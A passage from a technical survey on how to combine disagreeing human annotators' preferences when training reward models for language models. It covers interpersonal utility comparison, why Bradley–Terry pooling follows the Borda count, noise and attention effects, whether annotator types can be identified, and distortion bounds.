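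Their simplest example has two goods. Person s has utility

uˢ = xₛ + vˢ(yₛ),

where xₛ is how much of the first good they have, yₛ is how much of the second, and vˢ can be different for everybody. Economists call such a utility quasilinear. Giving anyone t extra units of the first good raises their utility by exactly t, however much they already have of either. So if Ana would give up 3 units of the first good for some improvement and Joel would give up 2, their gains are 3 and 2 on a shared scale.

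The general definition replaces the first good with any family of changes φₜ to the state of the world, where φₜ means "add t units". Adding zero units must change nothing, and adding t units and then t′ more must be the same as adding t + t′. People's utilities are interpersonally comparable, in Caradonna and Raines's sense, if one such family satisfies

uˢ(φₜ(x)) = uˢ(x) + t

for every person s and every state x in which the change is possible. The unit need not be a physical good. In another of their examples, people face lotteries over prizes that they all divide into good and bad. Each person's utility is the log odds of getting a good prize plus a personal term for which good or bad prize it is likely to be. Raising the log odds by one then adds one to everybody's utility.

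Caradonna and Raines consider a planner who uses only comparisons of gains, treats everyone alike, ranks two options using only people's utilities from those two, and always follows a preference that some people have and nobody opposes. If people's utilities are comparable in this sense, the planner must rank options by the sum of people's utilities. Economists have proved very similar results since the 1970s by assuming unit comparability. Caradonna and Raines use the common unit to justify that assumption.

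People's utilities can share a unit only if some possible change would please all of them, because more of the unit has to be good for everyone. No such change exists when a developer considers only two responses, A and B, and the annotators disagree about which is better. If Ana prefers A and Ben prefers B, shifting probability from B to A pleases Ana and displeases Ben. To get a common unit, the developer would need something else that they both want, such as a faster reply, and would have to find out how many seconds each would wait for their preferred response.

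At other times more than one unit satisfies the definition, and different units can lead to different totals and decisions. Caradonna and Raines say that a planner then needs a further economic or moral reason to choose between them. They also give an example where a familiar way of adding utilities has no common unit. Three households buy two goods, and the government can raise the same revenue by taxing either one. Suppose the unit is a proportional increase in everything a household consumes, so that a 1% increase counts the same for every household. The total loss is then about 0.65 from taxing the first good and 0.88 from taxing the second. Measuring each household's utility in money at one fixed set of prices reverses the order, with losses of 1.55 and 1.31. The richest household spends most of its budget on the first good, and the money measure gives its losses more weight. Although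 the money measure uses the same prices for everyone, its figures for the three households don't share a unit in Caradonna and Raines's sense.

Their theory describes when a planner can consistently treat different people's gains as if they were on one scale. They explicitly don't claim to measure "the literal felicities experienced by each individual". If Ana and Joel both have quasilinear utility in dollars, then dollars qualify as a common unit, even if a dollar brings Ana ten times the satisfaction it brings Joel. So a developer can use the theory to show that adding up payments is coherent, but not that it avoids the unfairness that critics of willingness to pay complain about.

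### From a person's worst outcome to their best

Relative utilitarianism uses each person's own range of utility as the unit. It gives everyone's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then adds up utilities across people. Karni and Weymark use lotteries to measure the utilities in between. If Joel is indifferent between response b and a lottery with a 70% chance of his best response and a 30% chance of his worst, then b has a utility of 0.7 for him. The strength of his preference for one response over another is the difference between their utilities.

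To get equal weights they add one axiom to Harsanyi's conditions. Suppose that Ana prefers p to q, Joel prefers q to p with equal strength, and nobody else cares. Then society should be indifferent between p and q. If both strengths are 0.2, Harsanyi's weighted sum gives

0.2w(Ana) − 0.2w(Joel) = 0,

so the two weights must be equal. The same argument works for any other pair of people.

Karni and Weymark say openly that this is a moral choice. Their ethical principle, like Robbins's, is to treat people as if they all had the same capacity for wellbeing, whether or not they do. They would not expect an objective measure of how much each person gains, if one existed, to match their own, and they give differences in capacity no weight. They also concede that their reasons for measuring strength of preference by probabilities, rather than by their square roots, for example, are contentious.

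Caradonna and Raines show that different common units lead to different ways of combining people's utilities. When everyone agrees on which prize is best and which is worst, as with sums of money, the unit behind relative utilitarianism is a shift of probability from the worst prize to the best. Shifting probability in some other direction gives one of Harsanyi's other weighted sums. If the unit is instead a proportional cut in the probabilities of all prizes except the worst, or the reverse, adding utilities leads to the product of people's gains over the worst prize, which economists call the Nash social welfare function. If people's preferences vary enough, these units and their combinations are the only ones possible.

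Range normalisation has a practical problem, which is that the range depends on which options are on the list. Suppose that Ana prefers A and Joel prefers B. With only those two responses available, each person's preference has a strength of 1 and the result is a tie. Now the developer adds a third response, C, which Ana loathes and Joel thinks is middling:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
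| Joel | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

B now wins easily, although neither person has changed their mind about A and B. A language model can produce almost any text, so a developer using this method would have to decide how bad the worst response on the list should be. The method also gives full weight to someone who barely cares about any of the options, because it stretches their tiny range of utilities to the same length as everyone else's.

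The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce tried to find scales that need no stretching. In Luce (2010), in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility for 2 of 3 types of people*, he starts from the fact that ordinary utility scales offer no principled way of choosing equal units for different people. He then looks at how people value two things received together, such as a cheque and a bill in the same post. For one type of person, the utility of receiving x and y together is

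U(x) + U(y) − U(x)U(y).

Doubling U would break this formula, so U cannot be rescaled. The formula also implies that the utility of gains approaches a ceiling of 1. For a second type of person, the formula has a plus sign before the product, and the utility of losses has a floor of −1. For a third type, utilities add, and U can be rescaled. Luce proposes comparing people of the first two types by setting their utilities equal. He didn't know how common each type was, and his only evidence was informal polls from his talks. Even if every annotator's utility had a ceiling, one would still have to assume that Ana's ceiling is as good for her as Joel's is for him.

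### The smallest difference a person notices

The third candidate for a shared unit is the just-noticeable difference, which psychologists define as the smallest change that a person detects with some fixed probability, typically 75%. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote that "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable."

Luce had shown in the 1950s how noticing could give a person's utilities a scale. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so a coffee drinker is indifferent between n grains and n + 1, whatever n is. If indifference carried over from each cup to the next, the drinker would be indifferent between no sugar and a whole bowl of it. Since people aren't, indifference must fail to carry over. Luce modelled this by saying that a person prefers x to y only when

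u(x) − u(y) > δ,

where δ is a threshold. One can then say how far apart two options are by counting the steps of size δ between them, and the count comes out the same for any utility function that fits the person's choices with that threshold.

Comparing two people still requires the claim that a step for one matters as much as a step for the other. Ng (1975), in *Bentham or Bergson?*, derived this claim from an assumption about majorities. If at least half the people prefer x to y and nobody prefers y to x, then x is better for society, with a small adjustment for groups with an odd number of members. Suppose a society has two members, and a change raises Ana's utility by slightly more than one step and lowers Joel's by slightly less than one. Ana prefers the change and Joel doesn't notice it, so it is better for society. The same holds with the names swapped. Since both amounts can be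 made as close to one step as we like, a step for Ana must count the same as a step for Joel.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, reach the same conclusion from an assumption that they find easier to accept. If a change affects only what one person gets, society should prefer it exactly when that person does. In particular, if the person can't tell the difference, society should be indifferent as well. So one noticeable step for any one person is one noticeable step for society, whatever everyone else has, and society's utility must go up with

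u₁/δ₁ + u₂/δ₂ + … + uₙ/δₙ,

at least when one compares options that are whole numbers of steps apart. Someone with a threshold half the size of another person's gets twice the weight. Argenziano and Gilboa call this weighted utilitarianism. Ng, in a later comparison of the two papers, points out that his own unweighted sum is the same thing, because he had already measured each person's utility in steps.

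The two sides disagree about whether it's acceptable to take things from people without their noticing. Argenziano and Gilboa object that Ng's assumption would justify taking one cent from Joel, who wouldn't notice, and giving it to Ana, who would. They think there is something deceptive about that. Ng answers that applying their own sum justifies the same transfer, which seems right, since both arrive at the same formula.

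Ng's other point matters more for language models. Argenziano and Gilboa's assumption covers changes to one person's goods when nobody else's goods change and nobody cares what others have. A model's trained behaviour is shared, so changing it for Ana changes it for Joel too. Ng suggests holding everyone else's utility fixed, which extends the argument to shared goods. But someone then has to establish that the others' utility hasn't changed, and Argenziano and Gilboa can no longer claim that purchase data are enough.

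### One noise parameter for everyone

The pooled Bradley–Terry model resembles this third choice of unit. Under that model, a person notices a gain 75% of the time when

σ(β × gain) = 0.75, which means gain = ln 3/β ≈ 1.1/β.

A person's just-noticeable difference is therefore about 1.1 divided by their β. Weighting people by the inverse of this difference is the same as weighting them by β, or measuring their gains as βu, in what could be called noise units. The choice of 75% doesn't affect the relative weights, because a threshold of 90% would double everyone's just-noticeable difference, to about 2.2/β.

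A developer who fits one β to everyone treats equal choice frequencies as equal gains, and so assumes that everyone's noise unit is worth the same. Theoretical work often does this too, without presenting it as a choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a standard goal as maximising the expected reward across annotators, and covers the case where each annotator chooses responses with probabilities proportional to exp(r). This formula has no separate β, so r is already in noise units before anyone averages it.

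Suppose that Ana prefers A to B by 4 noise units, while Ben and Cy each prefer B to A by 1. Ana picks A 98% of the time, and Ben and Cy each pick B 73% of the time. The three units give different answers:

| Unit | For A | For B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise units | 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | A |
| Each person's range | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | B |
| A shared good, such as seconds of waiting | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on what each would give up |

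Under equal ranges, B wins because Ben and Cy outvote Ana. With only two options, each person's favourite gets 1 and the other gets 0, so adding up the scores is the same as counting votes. The labels don't determine the winner in the third row. B wins by 6 to 5 if Ana would wait 5 seconds for her preferred response and Ben and Cy would wait 3 seconds each, but A wins if Ana would wait 10 seconds.

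Pooling labels only approximates summing noise units, because a pooled model learns from how often people choose each response, and that frequency can't exceed 100% however strong the preference. With equal numbers of labels from each person, A gets (98% + 27% + 27%)/3, or about 50.7% of the choices, so the pooled model scores A slightly above B, in agreement with the sum of noise units. If Ana's preference were 3 noise units instead of 4, the sum would still favour A by 3 to 2, but A's share of the choices would fall to 49.7% and the pooled model would favour B.

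### Whether discrimination should set a person's weight

Whether A is the better response for these three people depends on why Ana chooses so consistently. If all three have a β of 1, Ana gains 4 from A, Ben and Cy lose 1 each, and A is better. But Ana could have a β of 4 and gain only 1 from A, while Ben and Cy have a β of 0.5 and would each gain 2 from B. The labels would look identical, and B would be better, because Ben and Cy would gain 4 in total and Ana would lose 1.

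Argenziano and Gilboa argue that discrimination should set the weights, relying on examples where it agrees with common moral views. A disabled driver is likely to notice every extra hundred metres between the car park and the door, and a healthy driver might not, so the disabled driver should get the closer space. Somebody with nothing notices the first dollar, while somebody who spends $500 a day is unlikely to notice the 501st, so it makes sense to tax the second person more. In both cases, the person who notices more also seems to have more at stake. If one accepts that a step counts the same for everybody, the method also turns a moral dispute into a question about psychology that experiments could answer. Ng thinks experiments would be necessary because ordinary market data are too coarse.

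Argenziano and Gilboa also give an example where the method goes wrong. A connoisseur and a novice are to share two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. The connoisseur notices many steps of difference between the wines, and the novice notices hardly any. Counting steps gives the better bottle to the connoisseur, who may have developed his taste because he could afford to drink good wine for years. Argenziano and Gilboa admit that such conclusions can seem "blatantly outrageous". They respond by counting steps over time. If the novice drinks some of the good wine now, she may learn to appreciate it, and then two people can enjoy it later. This helps only novices who can learn, and it still values their drinking by how fine their taste becomes.

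Annotation seems more like the wine example than the parking space example. An expert programmer can tell two pieces of code apart more reliably than a beginner can, but the worse piece might prevent only the beginner from getting any work done. How reliably annotators tell responses apart also depends on working conditions, so a developer could probably raise Ana's weight by giving her more time to read each response. Whether annotators differ much in noise is an empirical question.

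The argument assumes that society should be indifferent to any difference the affected person can't detect. This is its least plausible part when applied to language models, because people often ask them about things they don't know. The assumption seems fine for a grain of sugar in coffee, where only the taste matters. But if one response gives the right dose of a medicine and another gives a dose that is slightly too high, Ben might choose between them at random, and he would still be worse off following the second.

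## Theory of what a reward model learns from pooled labels

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model fitted to pooled labels ranks responses by how often they win comparisons. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average utility, even if a gain of one unit of utility means the same for every annotator, because a response can win often while doing people less good on average than its rival.

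### How pooling ranks responses

An annotator's choice depends on things the reward model never sees, such as who the annotator is or how they understood the instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues call all of this hidden context. Averaging over it leaves one number for each pair, p(a, b), which is the share of comparisons with b that a wins. The Borda count of a is the average of p(a, b) over the other responses. Their theorem is that the fitted scores r satisfy

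r(a) > r(b) exactly when Borda(a) > Borda(b).

The theorem assumes that the developer has unlimited labels, picks pairs uniformly at random, and uses a reward model that can give each response any score.

The proof looks at where the fit stops improving. The log-likelihood peaks where, for every response a,

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b),

with both sums running over the other responses. If a meets each of the others once, the left side is the number of wins the model predicts for it and the right side is the number it gets on average. Now add ½ to both sides, as if a also tied with itself. The left side becomes the same increasing function of r(a) whichever response a is, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, long before anyone trained a reward model. Skipping the reward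 model doesn't avoid the result either, since *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization also follows the Borda count.

The assumption about sampling matters because a response's average share of wins depends on which responses it is compared with. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer A to B, 45% prefer B to A, and all of them choose consistently, so A gets the higher score. The developer then adds C, a paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below B. A still wins 55% of its comparisons, but B now wins 45% against A and 100% against C, which averages 72.5%. B therefore scores higher than A, although no annotator has changed their preference between them. This could easily happen, because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a correction that gives less weight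 to responses with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide how similar responses must be to count as close.

Some developers collect several labels on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. A reward model fitted to these labels ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the example with the paraphrase, A would win both its contests and still rank first.

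### Win rates and average utility

Ratings would give a different result from comparisons. If annotators could report their utilities as numbers on a common scale, a developer could fit the scores by least squares, and each response's score would converge to its average utility, because the mean of a set of numbers has the smallest average squared distance from them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which responses they find helpful, including whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather hear about something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This benefits the richer students slightly, but the poorer ones may not find out how they could afford college.

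Suppose that 80% of customers lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2 but wins only 20% of comparisons against omitting it. A reward model trained on consistent choices would therefore score omitting the grant higher, whereas regression on utilities would score mentioning it higher.

With more than two responses, if annotators choose consistently, a response's Borda count is the average of its percentile in each person's ranking. Moving a response from someone's 50th percentile to their 60th therefore counts the same whether the change benefits them greatly or makes no practical difference. When a person's utilities follow a bell curve, percentile changes little with utility at either end, so very good and very bad outcomes get less weight than they would in an average of utilities.

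The effect can be large. In a synthetic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues numbered the options from 0 to 1. Everyone got utility a from option a if a was below 0.8. From options above 0.8, half the people got 2a and the other half got nothing. The average utility of every option is therefore a, so option 1 has the highest average. But half the people prefer option 1 to every other option, and the other half prefer it to none, though they are indifferent between it and the other options above 0.8. Its Borda count is therefore about 0.55, the same as that of option 0.45, which everyone finds mediocre. An ordinary reward model learned scores that closely followed the Borda count.

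Whether this is a fault depends on the case. It hurts the low-income students, who care a lot about a response that most people don't want. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda count tends to favour responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable, and a developer might want that for reasons unrelated to average utility.

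The two rankings can also agree. Each person's utility for a response equals the response's average utility plus that person's departure from the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility if these departures are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each one, given a mild condition that excludes odd distributions. The chance that a beats b then depends only on the gap between their averages. These assumptions seem to fit annotators with slightly different tastes in style. They don't fit the Pell Grant response, because opinions of it are far more spread out than opinions of ordinary advice, with a few people at one extreme.

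One might hope that trouble arises only when the majority is wrong about which response is better on average. A second example from the same paper rules this out:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2 for everyone |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Share of wins | 60% against B, 60% against C | 40% against A, 90% against C | 40% against A, 10% against B |
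| Borda count | 60% | 65% | 25% |

In every pair, the majority picks the response with the higher average utility. The reward model still ranks B above A, because B beats C more often than A does.

No method of fitting the same labels would solve the problem in general. Suppose A gives everyone a utility of 0. In one population, B gives half the people 3 and the other half −1, so B is better by 1 on average. In another, B gives half the people 1 and the other half −3, so B is worse by 1 on average. If people always choose the option that gives them more utility, the labels split evenly in both populations. Any method that turns labels into scores must therefore rank A and B the same way in both, and that ranking is wrong for at least one.

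### What noisy choices reveal about the size of gains

The impossibility example assumed that people always pick the response they prefer. Real annotators sometimes make mistakes, which can help because, if the mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model, their rate indicates how much the two responses differ in utility.

Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer A by 0.1 and 40% prefer B by 1. The average gain from choosing A over B is

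0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.34,

so B is better on average. Give everybody the same noise parameter, β = 1. The first group picks A 52.5% of the time, since σ(0.1) ≈ 0.525, and the second group picks A 26.9% of the time, since σ(−1) ≈ 0.269. A then wins

0.6 × 0.525 + 0.4 × 0.269 ≈ 42%

of the comparisons, and the fitted score difference is log(0.42/0.58), or −0.31 before rounding the shares. The reward model ranks B first and even gets the size of the gap nearly right.

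If the annotators become more consistent (β = 20) but their utilities stay the same, the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second group almost never does. A then wins 53% of the comparisons, and the reward model ranks it first.

| β | A's share of wins | Fitted difference | Fitted difference ÷ β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.2% | −0.034 | −0.34 |
| 1 | 42.3% | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| 5 | 37.6% | −0.51 | −0.10 |
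| 10 | 43.9% | −0.25 | −0.02 |
| 20 | 52.8% | +0.11 | +0.01 |

Dividing the fitted difference by β converts it back to units of utility, so the last column can be compared with the true average of −0.34. The two match almost perfectly at β = 0.1 and poorly by β = 5, but the ranking stays correct until β is about 16. It switches when the first group picks A five times in six, which happens at 0.1β = log 5, because A then wins 0.6 × 5/6, or half, of all comparisons.

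The reason is the shape of the logistic curve. Near zero it is almost straight, with

σ(z) ≈ ½ + z/4.

If everyone's gains are small compared with their noise, A's share of wins is therefore about ½ + β × (average gain)/4, and we can calculate the average gain from the pooled labels. As gains grow, the curve flattens and further increases barely change A's share. When β is very large, every choice is nearly certain, so the pooled labels reflect only how many people prefer each option.

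The curve also limits what a developer can conclude from a given share of wins. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out, win rates can't reliably identify the response with the highest average utility unless the chance of choosing a response rises linearly with the gain. With β = 1, the labels would split evenly if every annotator were indifferent, but also if 90% preferred A by 0.22 and 10% preferred B by 10. In the second case, B would be better by 0.8 on average. Even a developer who knows β can't tell these populations apart without some reason to think that nobody's gain is very large.

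Noise also increases the number of labels needed. About 170 labels are enough to put A's share two standard errors below an even split when β = 1, but it takes about 14,000 when β = 0.1. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves more generally that the number of labels needed to tell which of two responses a person prefers grows at least in proportion to 1/(β × gain)². Developers therefore have good reason to want careful annotators. But when annotators disagree and some have much stronger preferences than others, making them all more careful can move the reward model away from average utility and towards a count of how many annotators prefer each response.

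### Annotators who differ in consistency or attention

Everyone had the same β in that example. When annotators differ, the more consistent ones have more influence on the score, because pooling roughly adds up each annotator's gain multiplied by their β, at least when choices are close to evenly split. Suppose Ana gains 1 from A and Joel gains 1 from B, but Ana's β is 0.5 and Joel's is 2. A wins 37% of their pooled comparisons, so the reward model scores B about 0.5 higher, although the two responses are equally good on average.

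The size of the bias depends on how much β varies between annotators. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenter had set the angles, so the analysis could compare each person's choices with the true gap. The slope of that relationship, which plays the role of β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people. Judging angles isn't much like judging chatbot responses, so the spread among annotators could be larger or smaller. If it were similar, the steadiest annotator's gains would count about six times as much as the least steady one's.

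Consistency can also vary from one pair to the next, because some differences are harder to spot. In the paper's terms, a comparison can be hard because the responses are close in quality or because the difference is hidden. A false claim in a fluent answer may matter a great deal and still produce labels near 50–50, from which a Bradley–Terry fit would estimate a tiny gap in quality.

If attention is equally weak on all pairs, it only shrinks all the scores by the same factor. Unequal attention can change the ranking. Suppose everyone agrees that A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, but they find it much easier to see the difference between B and C, perhaps because B and C share the same layout. The log odds in the paper's example are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C. With ε = 0.4, A beats each of the others 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. The majority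 is right about every pair, but B's average share of wins is 64% and A's is 60%, so the reward model ranks B first.

These win rates are almost the same as those in the table of A, B and C above, where people disagreed about how good A was. Here nobody disagrees, but the annotators attend to some differences more than others. A developer can't tell from the labels which case applies. This matters because better instructions or more time might fix uneven attention but wouldn't remove a real disagreement.

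Annotator biases unrelated to quality can distort the ranking too. If a familiar format, for example, adds a fixed amount bᵢ to the appeal of response i in every comparison, the fitted score is βuᵢ + bᵢ. The reward model then predicts the labels perfectly but misranks two responses whenever the bias favors the worse one by more than β times their difference in utility.

### When one score can fit everyone

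A developer could look for trouble by checking whether any single set of scores fits the win rates. Let L(a, b) be the log odds that a beats b. If scores r exist with L(a, b) = r(a) − r(b), then going round any loop of three responses gives

L(a, b) + L(b, c) + L(c, a) = 0,

because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The converse holds too. If the log odds sum to zero round every loop of compared pairs, of whatever length, a set of scores fits them exactly.

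*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives an example where this fails. Response 1 beats response 2 two-thirds of the time, 2 beats 3 two-thirds of the time, and 3 beats 1 two-thirds of the time. Three equal groups of consistent people could produce these rates if one group ranked the responses 1, 2, 3, another ranked them 2, 3, 1, and the last ranked them 3, 1, 2. Each of the log odds is log 2, so they sum to 3 log 2 instead of 0. The best-fitting reward model scores all three responses equally and predicts an even split for each pair.

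The condition can fail even without such a cycle. In the earlier table, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, which is a consistent order, but the log odds around the loop sum to about 2.2 instead of zero. More generally, if Ana's and Joel's choices each fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly, their pooled choices usually don't, because the log odds of an average share differ from the average of the log odds.

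Real reward models don't score each response freely. They turn the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compute the score from that. If the embedding can't distinguish responses 1 and 3, they get the same score whatever the annotators think. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* measures how much worse a reward model predicts labels than someone who knew every win rate, and proves that this excess loss splits exactly into two parts:

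excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same, and the agreement cost comes from the remaining win rates that the model's scores don't fit. A richer embedding, which keeps every distinction the old one made and adds more, can't increase the squared error behind the embedding loss. But the new distinctions can reveal disagreements that the old embedding had averaged away, which raises the paper's lower bound on the agreement cost. In the paper's tests on synthetic data and three real datasets (Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench), the total was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size, so a bigger reward model doesn't resolve disagreement between annotators.

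The Borda result can fail when the reward model is restricted. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a proof that, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, a response that every annotator prefers to another can still get the lower score. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, so the best overall fit may misrank that pair if that improves the fit to the others.

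*Attention Limited Reward Learning* tests how well a single score per model fits votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. Excluding ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes leaves 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. About 4.2% of the variation in log odds was cyclic, meaning it ran around loops of models in a way no single score can represent, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling error (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half a win for each side weakens the evidence to p = 0.06. Even at face value, the misfit amounts to only about 0.003 bits per comparison, so a single score describes these votes very well. However, these scores are for whole models, and averaging over thousands of prompts probably hides much of the disagreement about particular responses.

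Scores can also fit the labels well without tracking average utility. With only two responses, a single score always fits perfectly because there is no loop of comparisons that could be inconsistent. In the example with β = 20, the score fits perfectly but ranks the two responses wrongly.

### Why pairs don't reveal types of annotator

A developer who could sort anonymous labels by type of annotator could estimate each type's utilities separately and then average them. This would avoid the Borda count, though it would still require a common noise parameter or some other shared unit. The difficulty is finding the types without knowing who gave which label.

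An even split of labels on one pair of responses is not enough to identify the cause of the disagreement. Annotators could be choosing at random, or they could form two groups with firm, opposing preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility, that everyone thinks the responses are tied or can't be compared and picks at random only because they must choose one. A developer might average out the noise if choices are random, offer different models to two opposing groups, and ask for more information if people see a tie. But Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test based only on anonymous forced choices can tell such populations apart better than guessing.

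Two changes to the form would separate them. An option to abstain shows how many people see a tie. Asking some annotators the same question twice shows how much disagreement is stable, through the equation

(how often two annotators disagree) − (how often one annotator disagrees with themselves) = τ/2.

Here τ is the variance between annotators in their average answer, with A counted as +1 and B as −1. In the population with two firm camps, two random annotators disagree half the time and nobody disagrees with themselves, so τ is 1. If everyone chooses at random, both disagreement rates are one half and τ is 0. The equation assumes that annotators answer afresh the second time, which would fail if they remembered their first answer. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data.

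A reward model can still show that something is being averaged. Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that give each response a range of scores instead of one. In their dataset, half the labels mark the more helpful response and half mark the less harmful one. They relabelled some of the data with GPT-3.5 so that the prompt wouldn't give away the criterion. In one version of the method, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels alone and 77% for the harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% for the combined data. A drop like this is a useful warning, but it doesn't by itself show the developer whether the cause is a clash of values or a lot of noise.

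Comparing more responses at once doesn't necessarily help identify the groups' rankings. *MoPLEx* (2026) gives an example with four responses and two equal groups, one ranking them A, B, C, D and the other B, A, D, C. Suppose instead that the groups ranked them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. In both cases, half the people prefer A to B, half prefer C to D, and everyone prefers A and B to C and D, so every pair gives the same results. Rankings of any three of the four responses also give the same results. The cases differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, which anonymous labels on separate pairs don't record.

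A developer who wants to train a separate model for each group, or to protect whichever group is worse off, has to know which preferences are held by the same people. Maximizing average utility need not depend on this information.

Older statistical work on rankings supports the idea that pairs provide too little information. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by having a person choose a favourite from the whole list, then a favourite from what is left, and so on. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that rankings of 2k − 1 alternatives cannot identify a mixture of k types who each follow this model, by constructing two different mixtures that give every ranking the same probability. For two types, even complete rankings of three responses are therefore not enough, but the paper also proves that complete rankings of four or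 more are.

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) shows that partial rankings can serve the same purpose. With four responses, everyone's top three are enough, as are everyone's top two combined with labels on pairs. Choices of a single favourite from sets of two, three and four are also enough. In each case, annotators see all four responses at once for at least some questions, so the data record several of one person's preferences together.

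On this question, language-model researchers usually cite Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity: The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe the result as showing that pairwise preferences can't identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary, though they credit it to the wrong author.

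The extent of the failure depends on what the developer is willing to assume. *MoPLEx* applies the 2k − 1 limit to the number of responses an annotator ranks at a time, which would rule out pairs even for two types. In its synthetic test, pairs did no better than guessing when there were three or four types. But the limit in the 2016 theorem applies to the total number of alternatives, so it doesn't determine what pairs collected over many responses could reveal. Strong assumptions about the form of each type's choices can make up for some missing data. For example, *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) proves that a mixture of two Plackett–Luce types is identifiable with four or more items for all but exceptional values of the utilities. This result helps only if there are two types and each type's choices follow the Plackett–Luce model.

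It may be simpler to keep track of which annotator gave each label. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that, under mild conditions on how utilities depend on a response's features, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of types, but one is not. It reports a similar result for asking people to pick the best of three. Most developers already collect far more than two labels from each annotator, so they have the information they need until they discard the record of who gave each label.

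### Conditions under which pooling recovers average utility

Each condition below is sufficient for the pooled ranking to match average utility, provided that the annotators' utilities are in a common unit, everyone contributes the same number of labels, the developer samples pairs evenly, and the reward model can give each response any score.

- **Everyone has the same utilities and the same β.** The pooled win rates are then the same as each person's own, so the fitted score is β times the shared utility. This also recovers the relative sizes of gains.
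- **Everyone has the same β, and all gains are small compared with the noise.** The logistic curve is nearly straight in this range, so averaging choices is almost the same as averaging gains. Annotators may disagree about which response is better, and the relative sizes of average gains come out approximately right. Responses whose averages are nearly tied may still come out in the wrong order.
- **People's departures from the average are independent across responses and equally spread for each one.** The chance that one response beats another then depends only on the gap between their average utilities. This gives the right order but not necessarily the right sizes.
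- **Everyone chooses consistently, and each person's utilities rise in equal steps of the same size from their worst response to their best.** Winning one more comparison then always means one more step of utility, so the Borda count measures average utility exactly. With only two responses, this means that the people who prefer A gain as much from it as the others gain from B, and the majority is right.

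## Theory of how much average utility pooling can lose

Pooled labels can put the wrong response first, and the mistake may cost people a lot or hardly anything. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost with distortion, an idea from voting theory. A training method's distortion is the largest value that the ratio

(best achievable average utility) ÷ (average utility the method delivers)

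can take in any population the theory allows. A method with a distortion of 1 always does as well as a developer who knew everybody's utilities. A method with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of what was achievable, but there are populations where it delivers little more than half.

### The model behind the ratio

In Gölz and colleagues' model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. People choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, based on their own utilities. Everyone has the same β, but people can otherwise differ in any way. The developer gets unlimited labels but, in the basic case, only one from each person.

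The model therefore assumes that people's utilities share a common unit and that their choices are equally noisy, though choices can't establish either assumption. Any loss it predicts would arise even if we knew the common unit, because the loss comes from averaging many people's choices when how often they choose an option doesn't rise linearly with how much they gain from it.

Utilities run from 0 to 1, so the utilities of two responses can differ by at most 1. With β = 5, a person for whom they differ by 1 picks the better response 99.3% of the time.

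The ratio is also meaningful only if the utility scale has a meaningful zero. Suppose the best response has an average utility of 0.5 and the method delivers 0.4, a ratio of 1.25. Adding 1 to every utility reduces the ratio to 1.5/1.4, or about 1.07, without changing anyone's gains or choices. A claim that a method loses half the achievable utility therefore depends on where zero is, as well as on how much people gain.

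### A population where every pair splits evenly

No method can have a distortion of 1 when each person gives only one label. Gölz and colleagues prove this by constructing a population whose labels give no information about which response is best.

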